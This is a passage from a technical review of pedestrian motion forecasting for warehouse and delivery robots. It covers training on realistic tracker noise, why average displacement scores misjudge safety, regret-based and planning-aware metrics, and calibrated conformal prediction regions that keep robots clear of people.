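Here $n_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise and $\theta$ is 0.15. If the time step $\Delta t$ is one observation, 85% of each error carries over to the next observation. The scale $\sigma_i$ varies from person to person and comes from the measured errors of a real tracker.

If the errors in the straight-line example still have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, but 85% of each error carries over to the next position, the standard deviation of the eight-position forecast at 4.8 s rises from 0.24 m to 0.28 m, while that of the two-position forecast falls from 1.77 m to 0.69 m. Averaging still helps, but much less than before. A predictor trained on independent noise could therefore learn to average too much and respond too slowly when someone turns.

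The third part is distillation, in which a "student" model learns partly from a "teacher" model. The teacher receives clean histories, and the student receives noisy histories of the same people. The student learns to predict both the true future path and the teacher's average forecast. It doesn't copy the teacher's uncertainty, because the teacher's cleaner input can justify a lower uncertainty than the student's. Only the student runs after training.

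The team compared five regimes with the same uncertainty inputs and basic training objective. The table shows results on Oxford Town Centre for two of the predictors. Coverage is the share of true positions inside a region that should contain 95% of them, and area is the size of that region.

| Training regime | VISTA minADE20 (m) | VISTA coverage (%) | VISTA area (m²) | MART minADE20 (m) | MART coverage (%) | MART area (m²) |
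|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 | 25.6 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 83.3 | 10.8 |
| Clean tracks, Kalman filter in use | 0.69 | 45.6 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 75.1 | 4.69 |
| Tracker output | 0.91 | 73.2 | 4.04 | 0.68 | 95.0 | 8.83 |
| Clean tracks with added noise | 0.64 | 59.3 | 1.48 | 0.58 | 97.1 | 11.7 |
| Added noise and distillation | 0.56 | 86.2 | 8.03 | 0.51 | 97.5 | 8.79 |

The full method had the lowest minADE20 for all three predictors, on both video collections and in a further test on ETH/UCY. In the first row's regime, VISTA also received uncertainty inputs, but its 95% regions contained only about a quarter of true positions. This agrees with the 2021 finding that uncertainty inputs alone don't prevent overconfidence. A model trained on clean tracks has had no chance to learn how a large input uncertainty affects its errors.

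VISTA's coverage improved, but its average region grew from 0.84 m² to 8.03 m², equivalent to a circle's radius growing from 0.52 m to 1.60 m. A robot that had to keep out of such a region couldn't pass the person in many warehouse aisles. The regions were still too small, missing 13.8% of true positions instead of 5%. MART's result is better evidence of a real improvement, because its coverage rose from 83.3% to 97.5% while its regions became smaller.

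Training on the output of the robot's own tracker isn't clearly the right choice. For VISTA, it gave better coverage but a larger minADE20 than filtering the tracker output before giving it to a model trained on clean tracks. The model may also learn that tracker's peculiarities, which could be a problem after a software update.

The benefit of time-correlated noise depended heavily on the predictor. On Oxford Town Centre, independent Gaussian noise cut VISTA's minADE20 from 1.56 m to 0.92 m, and correlated noise cut it further to 0.64 m. For MART, the corresponding figures were 0.79 m, 0.60 m and 0.58 m, so independent noise alone gave nearly all of the gain.

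On VIRAT, distillation worked better when the student copied only the teacher's average forecast than when it also copied the teacher's uncertainty. Copying both gave MART a minADE20 of 0.56 m, no better than the 0.55 m it achieved with added noise and no teacher. Copying the average forecast alone lowered it to 0.43 m. The other two predictors showed the same pattern.

A robot's developer may not have access to the matching scores inside a commercial tracker, so Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested substitutes based on how much the detection boxes overlap. On the Oxford Town Centre dataset, the substitutes gave all three predictors better probability scores than the tracker's own matching scores, so the method doesn't require access to the tracker's internals.

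The results are strong evidence that training on realistic errors helps with surveillance video, but they don't establish how well it would work on a mobile robot. The cameras were fixed, and the training and test data came from different parts of the same videos, so some people may appear in both. A robot has a lower viewpoint, its own motion adds errors, and it may work in buildings that the model has never seen.

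The displacement scores also count only the best of 20 forecasts, which a robot can't identify in advance. With the full method, VISTA's best final error on Oxford Town Centre was 0.54 m, slightly less than its best average error of 0.56 m. Forecasts usually get worse with time, but the two scores can come from different forecasts.

Of the six forms, the method addresses jitter, drift and uncertainty about which detection to choose. Da Silva Martins and colleagues explicitly exclude missing positions and recovery from completed identity switches. The added noise also averages zero, whereas errors from hidden feet and blocked UWB signals tend to go in one direction.

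A developer could adapt the noise to a particular robot by comparing the robot's tracks with true positions from overhead cameras. This would capture biases as well as random errors, provided the recordings included people near shelves, people carrying boxes and people facing away from the robot. It would still leave out ghosts, because a track of a person who doesn't exist has no true position to be compared with.

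## Forecast accuracy and robot safety

Training on realistic tracking errors reduced the displacement errors in the surveillance tests, but this doesn't show that a robot using those forecasts would be safer. It might be, because the planner keeps the robot away from forecast positions, so more accurate forecasts should make it get in people's way less often. However, a benchmark score is evidence of safety only if errors matter equally in all directions, the average reflects the dangerous cases, the planner has access to the best of the 20 samples, and people behave around the robot as they did in the recording.

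### Equal errors with different consequences

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s and has two workers in view, both walking at 1.4 m/s. One has crossed the robot's path and is walking away from it. The other is walking toward the path and would reach the crossing point at the same moment as the robot. The robot is 2.2 m from that point, just far enough to stop 0.6 m short of it. That 0.6 m is the combined radius of the robot and the worker.

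Predictor A is right about the approaching worker but forecasts a speed of 0.8 m/s for the departing one. Predictor B makes the same mistake about the approaching worker instead. The mistake has an ADE of 1.56 m and an FDE of 2.88 m in both cases, so the predictors score the same. The robot brakes in time with predictor A, but with predictor B it keeps going because the forecast shows it passing the worker with 0.78 m between their centres. If the speed estimate doesn't improve, the path looks clear until the robot is 1.7 m from the crossing point. The robot then brakes too late and hits the worker at about 0.9 m/s.

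ADE is an average, so it sets no limit on individual errors. If every forecast position were within 0.2 m of the truth, adding 0.2 m to the safety radius would cover the error in any direction. A predictor with a lower ADE should also make fewer dangerous errors if its errors go in all directions, but sensor errors tend to favour certain directions. A worker emerging from behind a shelf seems to walk too slowly, and a blocked UWB signal usually makes a person seem too far away. Either error can make the robot's path look clear when someone is about to cross it.

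### What the average leaves out

Suppose a test set has 1,000 forecasts, and in 10 of them the person is about to cross a robot's path. A predictor with an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.30 m on the other 990 and 1.5 m on those 10 has an overall ADE of 0.31 m. A new version that reduced the error on the 990 by 5% but doubled it on the 10 would still have an overall ADE of 0.31 m.

Averaging over time has a similar effect. Only the first four of the 12 forecast positions matter for the robot's emergency stop. If the error grows steadily, those four contribute 13% of the ADE.

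Instead of averaging over everyone, developers can calculate the average displacement error (ADE) separately for people who come near the robot's planned path, and for only the first 2 s of each forecast. This is an easy improvement, but the ETH and UCY recordings contain no robot, so developers have to add a hypothetical robot path or record new data. There would also be few dangerous cases, which makes the filtered score less certain.

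### The best of 20 samples

Scoring only the best of several sampled forecasts can make a crude predictor look good. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested a model that repeats a person's last observed step. Its average displacement error (ADE) on ETH/UCY was 0.39 m. They then made 20 copies of each forecast, turned each copy by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25°, and scored only the copy closest to the person's actual path. The ADE fell to 0.28 m, although the random turns contain no information about where anyone will go.

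One defence of minADE20 is that a planner can use all 20 samples without knowing which is best. If the planner keeps the robot away from every sample, it is important that at least one is close to the pedestrian's true path, and minADE20 measures the error of the closest one. But the score does not reflect the other 19, which could be scattered widely enough to leave the robot no way through. A planner that instead averages the cost over all samples gives a single sample showing a collision only 5% of the weight.

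*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports the mean error over 20 samples instead of the minimum. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports both. Reporting both is better because the minimum shows whether any sample came close to the true path, and the mean how far the samples strayed from it overall.

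### People who react to the robot

Open-loop evaluation compares a model's forecasts with recorded pedestrian movements, which the forecasts cannot affect. In closed-loop evaluation, the robot acts on the forecasts, and people's reactions to the robot affect whether those forecasts come true.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared simple and learned predictors, using two planners in a traffic simulator. Driving performance, a combination of safety, comfort and speed, correlated strongly with prediction errors measured while the simulated car drove, but not strongly with errors on a fixed dataset. They call the difference between the dataset and driving conditions the "dynamics gap". Slow predictors could also make driving worse, even if they were accurate. These results suggest that average displacement error (ADE)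 may be a useful measure if developers collect it on a moving robot.

Trials with real people are less encouraging. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni et al., 2026), 80 people built block towers in pairs while a robot drove among them. Half worked with a small robot in Michigan and half with a much larger one in Toulouse. Each pair did five trials with the same controller, which used a different predictor, or none, in each trial.

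Like the delivery robot's planner, the controller used model predictive control, which repeatedly searches for the best series of commands. The robot carries out only the start of each series before the next search.

Stratton and colleagues measured the ADE during the trials, so it included people's reactions. Even so, lower ADE was associated with lower team productivity, and ADE was not significantly related to people's discomfort. One reason is that forecasts with nearly the same ADE differed widely in errors in speed and directness. As in the warehouse example, underestimating someone's speed can make a robot cut in front of them.

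The study is strong evidence that ADE poorly predicts how useful and comfortable a robot's navigation is. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because the robot's top speed was 0.3 m/s and the outcomes didn't include a collision rate. The study also didn't test sensor errors, since motion-capture cameras supplied everyone's position.

Stratton and colleagues estimated how much a robot and the people around it each changed course to avoid a future collision. The robot did more to avoid collisions than the people did at both sites, and in Michigan people on average moved slightly towards a collision. They may have found the small robot easy to ignore. These results give good reason to doubt that people treat robots as they treat each other. A predictor trained on pedestrians who make room for each other could therefore overestimate how much people will make room for a robot.

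### Constant velocity against learned predictors

The constant-velocity model is a useful check on whether a lower benchmark error is worth the added complexity. In Schöller and colleagues' comparison, it had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 m on ETH/UCY, while two then-leading neural networks that made single forecasts had errors of 0.44 m and 0.45 m. A version with random turns also beat Social GAN, a learned model that produces many samples, with an ADE of 0.28 m compared with 0.32 m.

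That result is out of date for the benchmark. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a best-of-20 error of 0.22 m for LMTraj-SUP, a predictor based on a language model. *TrajEvo* (2025) also ranks MoFlow, a recent neural network, ahead of both hand-written and automatically designed rules. Constant velocity with sampling still came second among those rules, however.

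The benefit of learning is less clear on robots. In the trials by Stratton and colleagues, the constant-velocity predictor had the lowest ADE at both sites, 1.15 m in Michigan and 0.93 m in Toulouse. A transformer trained on one of the ETH/UCY scenes had ADEs of 1.20 m and 1.09 m. However, the robot accelerated more gently with the transformer, so the less accurate predictor was better in at least one respect.

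*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) compared constant velocity prediction with S-GAN on a self-balancing robot in a 3.6 × 4.5 m space. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres.

| Behaviour of the people | Constant velocity | S-GAN, 1 sample | S-GAN, 20 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walking normally | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
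| Not giving way | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Turning back suddenly | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

S-GAN with 20 samples had the lowest error in every condition, but clearance and travel time didn't differ significantly between the predictors. Part of S-GAN's advantage may come from the scoring, since the plotted errors use only the sample closest to the pedestrian's actual path, and the averages in the table probably do too. The planner considered robot paths only 1 s long, and a straight-line forecast is often close enough over that time. With 10 or 20 trials per predictor in each condition, the tests could also have missed a moderate difference in clearance.

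Constant-velocity prediction is known to be weak in crowds because it assumes that nobody will make room. *Winding Through* (2021) links this to the freezing robot problem, and *DynoSLAM* (2026) describes straight-line forecasts that predict collisions where people would curve away. Such forecasts usually make the robot too cautious, which delays it but is seldom dangerous. They are more dangerous when someone turns towards the robot. Developers still choose the method for its simplicity. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), for example, uses it for people walking straight.

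### A learned predictor on a delivery robot

Aslam and colleagues drove a delivery robot through ten scenes twice, once with Social-Implicit, a small learned predictor, and once with a constant-velocity predictor, so forecast errors can be compared directly with the robot's behaviour. The robot had a LiDAR, two depth cameras and a speed limit of 1 m/s. Each table cell gives the learned predictor's result first. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower jerk means a smoother ride.

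| Measure | 1 person | 2 people | 3 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADE (m) | 0.46 / 1.66 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.94 |
| FDE (m) | 0.69 / 2.85 | 0.86 / 1.34 | 0.87 / 1.65 |
| Smallest distance to a person (m) | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.19 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| Time to goal (s) | 14.8 / 18.8 | 24.8 / 19.8 | 21.2 / 18.7 |

The learned predictor had lower forecast errors and kept the robot farther from people at all three densities. It also gave a smoother ride with one or three people, but made no difference with two. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the robot reached its goal faster with the learned predictor, but their figures support this only for one person. With two or three people, the robot took longer.

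The agreement on clearance is encouraging, but each predictor had only three or four scenes at each density. The constant-velocity errors also seem too high. With one person walking a set route, the ADE was 1.66 m, more than four times its value on ETH/UCY. Tracking noise may be the cause, since it can badly distort a velocity estimated from two positions. If so, the learned predictor's advantage may come partly from smoothing its input, and a line fitted through eight positions would be a fairer baseline.

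In Aslam and colleagues' results, the learned forecast was narrower than the constant-velocity forecast and probably overconfident. In its widest direction, it had a standard deviation of about 0.13 m, against 0.35 m for constant velocity, although its average error was around half a metre. These figures suggest that broader forecasts did not cause the robot's caution among several people, which is the explanation the paper gives. The planner also does not use the forecast's spread, so a broader forecast wouldn't have increased the clearance.

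Social-Implicit's ADE was 0.64 m on the ETH recordings and 0.53 m on the robot. The people and routes differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the robot act on the model's forecasts.

### Measures tied to the robot's decision

One alternative is to give more weight to errors that affect the robot's plan. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) learn a cost function from examples of good driving, then calculate how sensitive the cost is to each forecast. In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts each had an ADE of 0.075 m. The weighted error rose to 0.10 m for the forecast that veered into the vehicle's path and stayed at 0.075 m for the one that veered away.

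This version of the weighting would add no weight to predictor B's mistake in the warehouse. It adds weight only when the cost is more sensitive to the forecast than to the person's true path, and a forecast that wrongly shows the robot's path as clear makes the cost less sensitive. The measure therefore penalises false alarms more than missed dangers, although a developer could correct this by counting differences in both directions.

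Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, look at the decision itself. Their measure, called regret, compares what the robot did with what it should have done, given how people actually moved:

$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_{a} P(a \mid h) - P(\hat{a} \mid h) .$$

Here $h$ is the recorded movement of the people, $\hat{a}$ is the action the robot took and $a$ is any action it could have taken. $P$ is the probability that the planner would have chosen an action if it had known $h$ in advance. With predictor A, the robot brakes, which is the best choice in hindsight, so its regret is zero. With predictor B, it drives on when braking would have been far better, so its regret is high.

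The method calculates regret from probabilities because differences in a planner's reward are hard to compare between situations. In one example, a collision and an unnecessarily sharp swerve had almost equal regret when measured in rewards, 11.4 and 11.7. When measured in probabilities, the regret was 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

In 96 simulated driving scenes, the 20 with the highest ADE overlapped by only 35% with the scenes selected by regret. In one scene selected only by ADE, the predictor was repeatedly wrong about a car too far away to matter. In a test on a small indoor robot, regret was 0.31 when a wrong forecast brought the robot too close to a person and 0.05 when a wrong forecast made no difference.

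Nakamura and colleagues then retrained the predictor on different selections of scenes. The table gives results for high-regret scenes that they had kept out of training. The collision cost is the total penalty for the car's collisions.

| Scenes used for retraining | ADE (m) | Collision cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.639 | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 0.366 | 7.2 |
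| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 0.326 | 1.2 |

Both columns give the same ranking, which is a point in favour of ADE. But the improvements differ greatly in size, with ADE falling by 2% and the collision cost by 69% between the last two rows. There were only three such test scenes, so the exact figures mean little. In the low-regret scenes, a lower ADE didn't reliably go with a lower collision cost.

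Regret is also unreliable when sensors fail, because it is calculated from the robot's own record of where people went. If the robot never detected a worker, the worker is missing from the record and driving on looks like the right decision. Braking for a false LiDAR detection also looks justified, because the record shows a person there. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that tracking failures can corrupt the result. A warehouse could avoid this by calculating regret from overhead cameras instead of the robot's sensors.

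Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found only a weak relationship between ADE and driving performance in 9,059 road scenarios. Their proposed score combines the forecast error with the spread of the forecasts, and a neural network weights the two according to the difficulty of the scene. It gives more weight to spread at a busy junction, where a planner needs to account for everything a driver might do, and more to error on a quiet road. They report that this score is more closely related to driving performance than ADE is. But the spread term also rewards forecasts of places where nobody would go, which could needlessly block a robot in a narrow aisle.

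### The case for keeping ADE and FDE

A developer can calculate ADE and FDE for thousands of recorded people without a planner or a robot, and without putting anyone at risk. A closed-loop trial with real people takes far more work. The trial by Stratton and colleagues needed 48 sessions of up to 50 minutes, and technical problems made eight of them unusable.

Accuracy measures also allow two teams with different robots to test their predictors on the same recordings and get comparable results, provided they use the same number of samples. Regret depends on the planner, so changing the planner can change the regret even if the forecasts stay the same. Ivanovic and Pavone similarly argue against tying a measure to one planner, because a poor result could then be due to either the predictor or the planner.

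Both scores are useful for screening. A predictor that can't beat a well-filtered constant-velocity forecast on clean recordings needs some other advantage to justify its complexity. If a predictor's errors after 2 s are often larger than the free space in an aisle, it isn't ready to control a robot there. The scores are more informative when reported separately for early and late steps. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does this for road vehicles, reporting displacement error and collision rate every half second.

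A good accuracy score justifies testing a predictor on a robot, but not relying on it near people. For the warehouse robot, the more relevant figure is how often the predictor forecasts a clear path when someone is about to step into it. Counting these cases requires measuring people's true positions from outside the robot, including the positions of people the robot never detected.

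## Calibrated forecasts and conformal guarantees

A robot would follow fewer of these falsely clear paths if each forecast came with a reliable estimate of how wrong it might be, because the planner could then leave room for the error. Such an estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, regions meant to contain a person 95% of the time should do so in about 95 of every 100 cases.

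Calibration is different from accuracy. A useful prediction region has to reach its stated coverage and still leave the robot room to pass. A circle with a 20 m radius around every worker would almost never miss, but it would prevent the robot from moving. Learned predictors often fall short of their stated coverage, as with the surveillance-trained model whose 95% regions contained about a quarter of true positions.

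Conformal prediction corrects miscalibrated prediction regions by sizing them from the predictor's past errors. It works with any predictor and doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed. However, its assumptions about the data can all fail in a warehouse with glass, shelving and UWB tags.

### Sizing a region from past errors

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that several later methods build on. The developer sets aside some recordings of people that played no part in training, runs the predictor on them and notes how far off each forecast was, for example at 2.0 s. These distances are the error scores. The developer sorts the $K$ scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

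$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil ,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. That score becomes the radius of a circle around every new forecast. With 99 scores and a 95% target, $p = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the radius is the 95th smallest error.

The next person's score and the 99 old ones make 100 scores. If the next person is no different from the others, their score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This is true even if the predictor is bad, but the circle is then larger.

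Conformal guarantees require the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Scores from independent recordings of separate people meet this requirement. Al-Tawil and colleagues ran their pipeline on 145 overlapping windows of one person walking indoors. These windows would not count as 145 exchangeable scores, because neighbouring windows share most of their data.

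The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 recordings that the developer might have collected. A set that happens to contain too few large errors gives a radius that is too small. For about one set in ten, the true coverage is below 92%. Coverage varies less from set to set when each set contains more recordings.

### Covering a whole path

A planner needs a region for each of the 12 forecast steps. If each region misses the pedestrian 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 12 misses could be as high as 60%. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the tolerated miss rate by the number of steps. Each step gets 5%/12, or about 0.42%, and the chance of any miss is at most the sum of these rates, which is 5%.

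This takes more data. With 99 scores and a miss rate of 0.42%, the formula asks for the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, and the method returns an infinite radius. The smallest number of scores that gives a finite radius satisfies

$$K + 1 \ge \frac{12}{0.05} = 240 ,$$

so the developer needs at least 239. With exactly 239, the radius at each step is the largest error in the whole set, and a single odd recording can determine how much room the robot gives everyone. Covering only the four steps that matter for the emergency stop would take 79.

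Another option is to give each recorded path a single score. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step and use the largest ratio as the path's score. If the score selected from the ranking is 2 and the typical errors are 0.1 m at one step and 0.4 m at another, the radii are 0.2 m and 0.8 m. That score covers every step jointly, and 19 independent paths are enough for a finite 95% region. Using so few would still be rash, since the radius would again depend on the worst path in the set.

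### Keeping the robot out of the regions

The delivery robot's planner kept a distance of at least $r_r + r_p$ from each forecast position. The conformal version adds the radius $C_t$ for that step:

$$\lVert (x_t, y_t) - \hat{p}^{\,i}_t \rVert \;\ge\; r_r + r_p + C_t .$$

If the person is inside the region, the forecast is wrong by at most $C_t$, and the robot is still at least $r_r + r_p$ from the person's actual position. Lindemann and colleagues prove that if the planner can satisfy the distance constraint at every step from the start, the whole path is collision-free with probability at least 95%.

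In the earlier example, predictor B underestimated the approaching worker's speed, and the robot kept driving because the forecast left 0.78 m between their centres. With a conformal radius of 0.5 m, the planner would require 1.1 m, so the robot would brake. This would prevent the collision even though the forecast error at the closest point is 1.03 m, which puts the worker outside the conformal region.

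A clearance of 1.1 m on each side of a worker blocks a strip 2.2 m wide, the full width of many aisles, and the clearance grows for forecasts further ahead. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may find no permissible path, so in their main method the robot replans at every step with fresh forecasts. To extend the guarantee to an entire journey, they divide the allowed miss rate by the number of steps in the journey. A ten-minute delivery has 1,500 steps of 0.4 s, and covering them all jointly at 95% would take at least 29,999 calibration paths. They demonstrated the method in simulation, including on a self-driving car at a junction full of pedestrians.

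### Gaussian forecasts

Many learned predictors already output a Gaussian distribution of positions, and a planner can read a region directly from it. For a round Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ along each axis, the circle that should contain 95% of positions has a radius of

$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln 0.05} \approx 2.45\,\sigma .$$

This improves on a single conformal radius for everyone because the predictor can give a small region to a worker walking steadily down an aisle and a large one to a worker hesitating at a corner.

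However, $\sigma$ is itself an output of the model and can be badly wrong. The delivery robot's overconfident forecasts imply a 95% radius of about 0.32 m, which is less than their average error.

A developer can combine the two methods by dividing each calibration error by the $\sigma$ that the model gave for that forecast, then ranking the ratios. If the 95th smallest of 99 ratios is 3.4 instead of 2.45, drawing each circle with a radius of $3.4\sigma$ restores 95% coverage. The circles become 39% wider and their area nearly doubles, but they are still larger for people whose forecasts have a larger $\sigma$. Rescaling doesn't help when a worker could turn left or right and the Gaussian has its only peak in the middle. The region must then cover both turns and the space between them, where the worker is unlikely to go.

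### Adjusting the regions during use

A fixed calibration set becomes outdated when people's behaviour changes. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, instead let the robot calibrate while it drives. It makes a forecast, waits to see where the person went, and updates a working miss rate $\delta_t$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t) ,$$

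where $e_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, $\delta$ is the target and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. The robot uses $\delta_t$ to choose the rank in its list of recent errors. With a 5% target and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the region. Each success raises it by 0.05, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

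The guarantee holds even if people's behavior changes. If the working rate $\delta_t$ starts at 5%, the average coverage over $T$ steps is at least $0.95 - 6/T$. After 600 steps, or four minutes, average coverage is at most one percentage point below 95%. This bound holds because a run of misses lowers $\delta_t$ until it falls below zero and the region becomes infinite, so the next person can't be outside it.

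The same mechanism can be slow to protect. With these settings, going from the starting rate to an infinite region takes six misses in a row, or 2.4 s, which is longer than the warehouse robot's 1.8 s emergency stop. The robot also can't check a 2.0 s forecast until 2.0 s have passed, so the encounter may be over before it can correct anything.

The formal guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. Dixit and colleagues use the same update for later steps but don't claim the guarantee for them. In one 0.4 s step the warehouse robot travels 0.6 m, well short of its 1.58 m stopping distance. Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee, which, unlike a pedestrian, can't decide to change course.

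### When people differ from the calibration data

Suppose a developer records calibration data on workers during a quiet morning, and the robot then drives through a shift change, when people hurry and cut across corners. The prediction errors now come from a different distribution, so the ranked score no longer guarantees the promised coverage.

In the method of Rahaman and colleagues, the robot measures some feature of current conditions, which in their experiment is how fast people are moving sideways. A generative model trained on several sets of conditions then produces artificial error scores for the measured conditions. Because these scores are not exact, the method adds a correction to the radius. In the version they tested, $r$ is the most by which a real score could exceed its artificial counterpart, so adding $r$ to the ranked score restores the coverage. If the artificial scores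 give a radius of 0.5 m and the real errors could be up to 0.2 m larger, the robot uses 0.7 m.

Rahaman and colleagues say that $r$ cannot be known without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data collected under the new conditions or, if they have no such data, from the most similar conditions they have seen. This is reasonable for a gradual change, such as a busier afternoon, but it gives little protection against something new, such as the first day with a group of visiting schoolchildren.

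The test used a simulated vehicle and two moving obstacles in a corridor, with a 90% coverage target and ten increasingly different sets of conditions. Fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle followed its initial plan without replanning. Both robust versions maintained the target coverage with almost no safety violations. When the vehicle replanned as it moved, collisions became less common even where coverage had deteriorated, so the safety results depend on replanning as well as on the prediction regions.

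The test conditions were mild, with obstacles moving only 0.05 m/s faster than in the original calibration data. Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial scores also raised computation time to as much as half a second per step, compared with 42 ms for planning alone. The warehouse robot would travel up to 0.75 m in that half second.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) changes the shape of the region as well as its size. Forecast errors often lie mainly in one direction, such as along a person's path when the predictor misjudges their speed. A circle must be large enough for the worst direction. If errors reach 0.8 m along the path but only 0.2 m across it, a circle covers 2.0 m² and an ellipse covers 0.5 m², so the robot may have room to pass beside the ellipse.

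The method estimates the ellipse's shape for each person from their past errors $e$. It then scores a new error by

$$\sqrt{e^{\top} S^{-1} e} ,$$

where the matrix $S$ describes the shape. An error along the long axis therefore counts for less than an equal error across it. An adaptive update like the one above sets the overall size. The regions enter the robot's training as a cost for getting too close, so the robot learns to avoid them but can still drive into one.

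Li and colleagues trained the robot in a simulated crowd of 20 people and tested it on kinds of movement that were absent from training. The target coverage was 90%. The table compares the ellipses with adaptive circles from an earlier method.

| Movement | Forecast | Coverage with circles (%) | Coverage with ellipses (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| People crossing the robot's route | 1 step ahead | 76.7 | 81.4 |
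| People crossing the robot's route | 2 steps ahead | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| People merging into the robot's route | 1 step ahead | 82.9 | 87.1 |
| People merging into the robot's route | 2 steps ahead | 85.3 | 87.9 |

The ellipses were clearly an improvement, covering more positions with an average area of 0.35 m² instead of 0.89 m². Even so, none of the results reached 90% coverage. One reason is that Li and colleagues limit the size of the regions so that the robot can still get through the crowd, and they acknowledge that this removes the nominal guarantee. Many robots will face the same choice, because a region that has no size limit will eventually fill the aisle.

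With the same training method, the robot collided in 21.4% of runs with ellipses and 25.5% with circles when people crossed its route. When people suddenly sped up, the rates were almost equal, at 24.3% and 25.1%. The tests were deliberately hard, with up to 12 people crossing at about 1.8 m/s. The collision rate in familiar conditions was 2.2%, and the tenfold increase is a reason for caution about relying on adaptation to handle a new crowd. Li and colleagues also ran the system on a small wheeled robot with a LiDAR, but report no coverage or collision figures from it.

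### When the robot's caution changes people's behaviour

Suppose a developer collects calibration data with a robot that drives straight to its goal, then has the robot plan around conformal regions. The robot now slows earlier and passes people at a greater distance. They respond by hesitating, waving it through or walking in front of it, so the prediction errors measured during calibration are no longer representative. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's behaviour does not change the distribution of pedestrian trajectories, and argue that this approximately holds when a vehicle drives conservatively.

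Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated two or three agents with car-like steering that planned their own paths and reacted to each other. One approach calibrated the regions once, on data from before any agent used them. The other repeatedly collected new data with the current regions in use and recalculated the radii until they settled. They also tried retraining the predictor in each round. The table gives the share of true positions outside the regions.

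| Simulation | Target (%) | Calibrated once (%) | Recalibrated in rounds (%) | Recalibrated and retrained (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two agents, one using regions | 15 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Three agents, all using regions | 10 | 40.4 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

The one-off calibration produced regions that were far too large with two agents and far too small with three. In the two-agent case, the cautious agent took long detours or got stuck facing the other one. A developer can't fix this by adding a safety factor in the direction that seems prudent, because the direction of the error isn't known in advance.

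Recalibrating in rounds brought the miss rates much closer to the targets, although one was still slightly too high. With two agents, it also raised the success rate from 90.5% to 96.5% of runs. With three agents, the success rate fell slightly to 87.5%, and it rose to 97% only with retraining.

Whether the rounds settle depends on how strongly people react. Suppose the developer enlarges the radius by 10 cm, and people's reaction increases the ranked error by 5 cm. The next round adds 5 cm, the one after it 2.5 cm, and the total approaches 20 cm. If 10 cm of extra radius instead increased the error by 12 cm, each round would add more than the last. Binny and Dixit prove that the radii converge if the reaction is smaller than the change that caused it. They did not find convergence in every case, since with three agents and no retraining the radii began to drift again after seeming to settle.

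Cherenson and Panagou (2026) point out in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that even a process that converges gives no guarantee for the rounds before convergence. In a warehouse, those rounds would take place around real workers. Their method adds a margin for the largest change in error that each update could cause, which gives a guarantee after every update. They can calculate this margin because they work with teams of cooperating robots whose control rules they know. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how warehouse workers react to a more cautious robot.

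Binny and Dixit's agents were not pedestrians either, so the size of the effect in a real building is unknown. The final calibration data should come from the robot driving exactly as it will in use, and recalibration should follow any change to the regions, speed limit or planner.

### When the recorded positions are wrong

Calculating an error score requires the person's true position, but the robot often has only its own later measurement, which may contain the same kind of sensor error that distorted the forecast.

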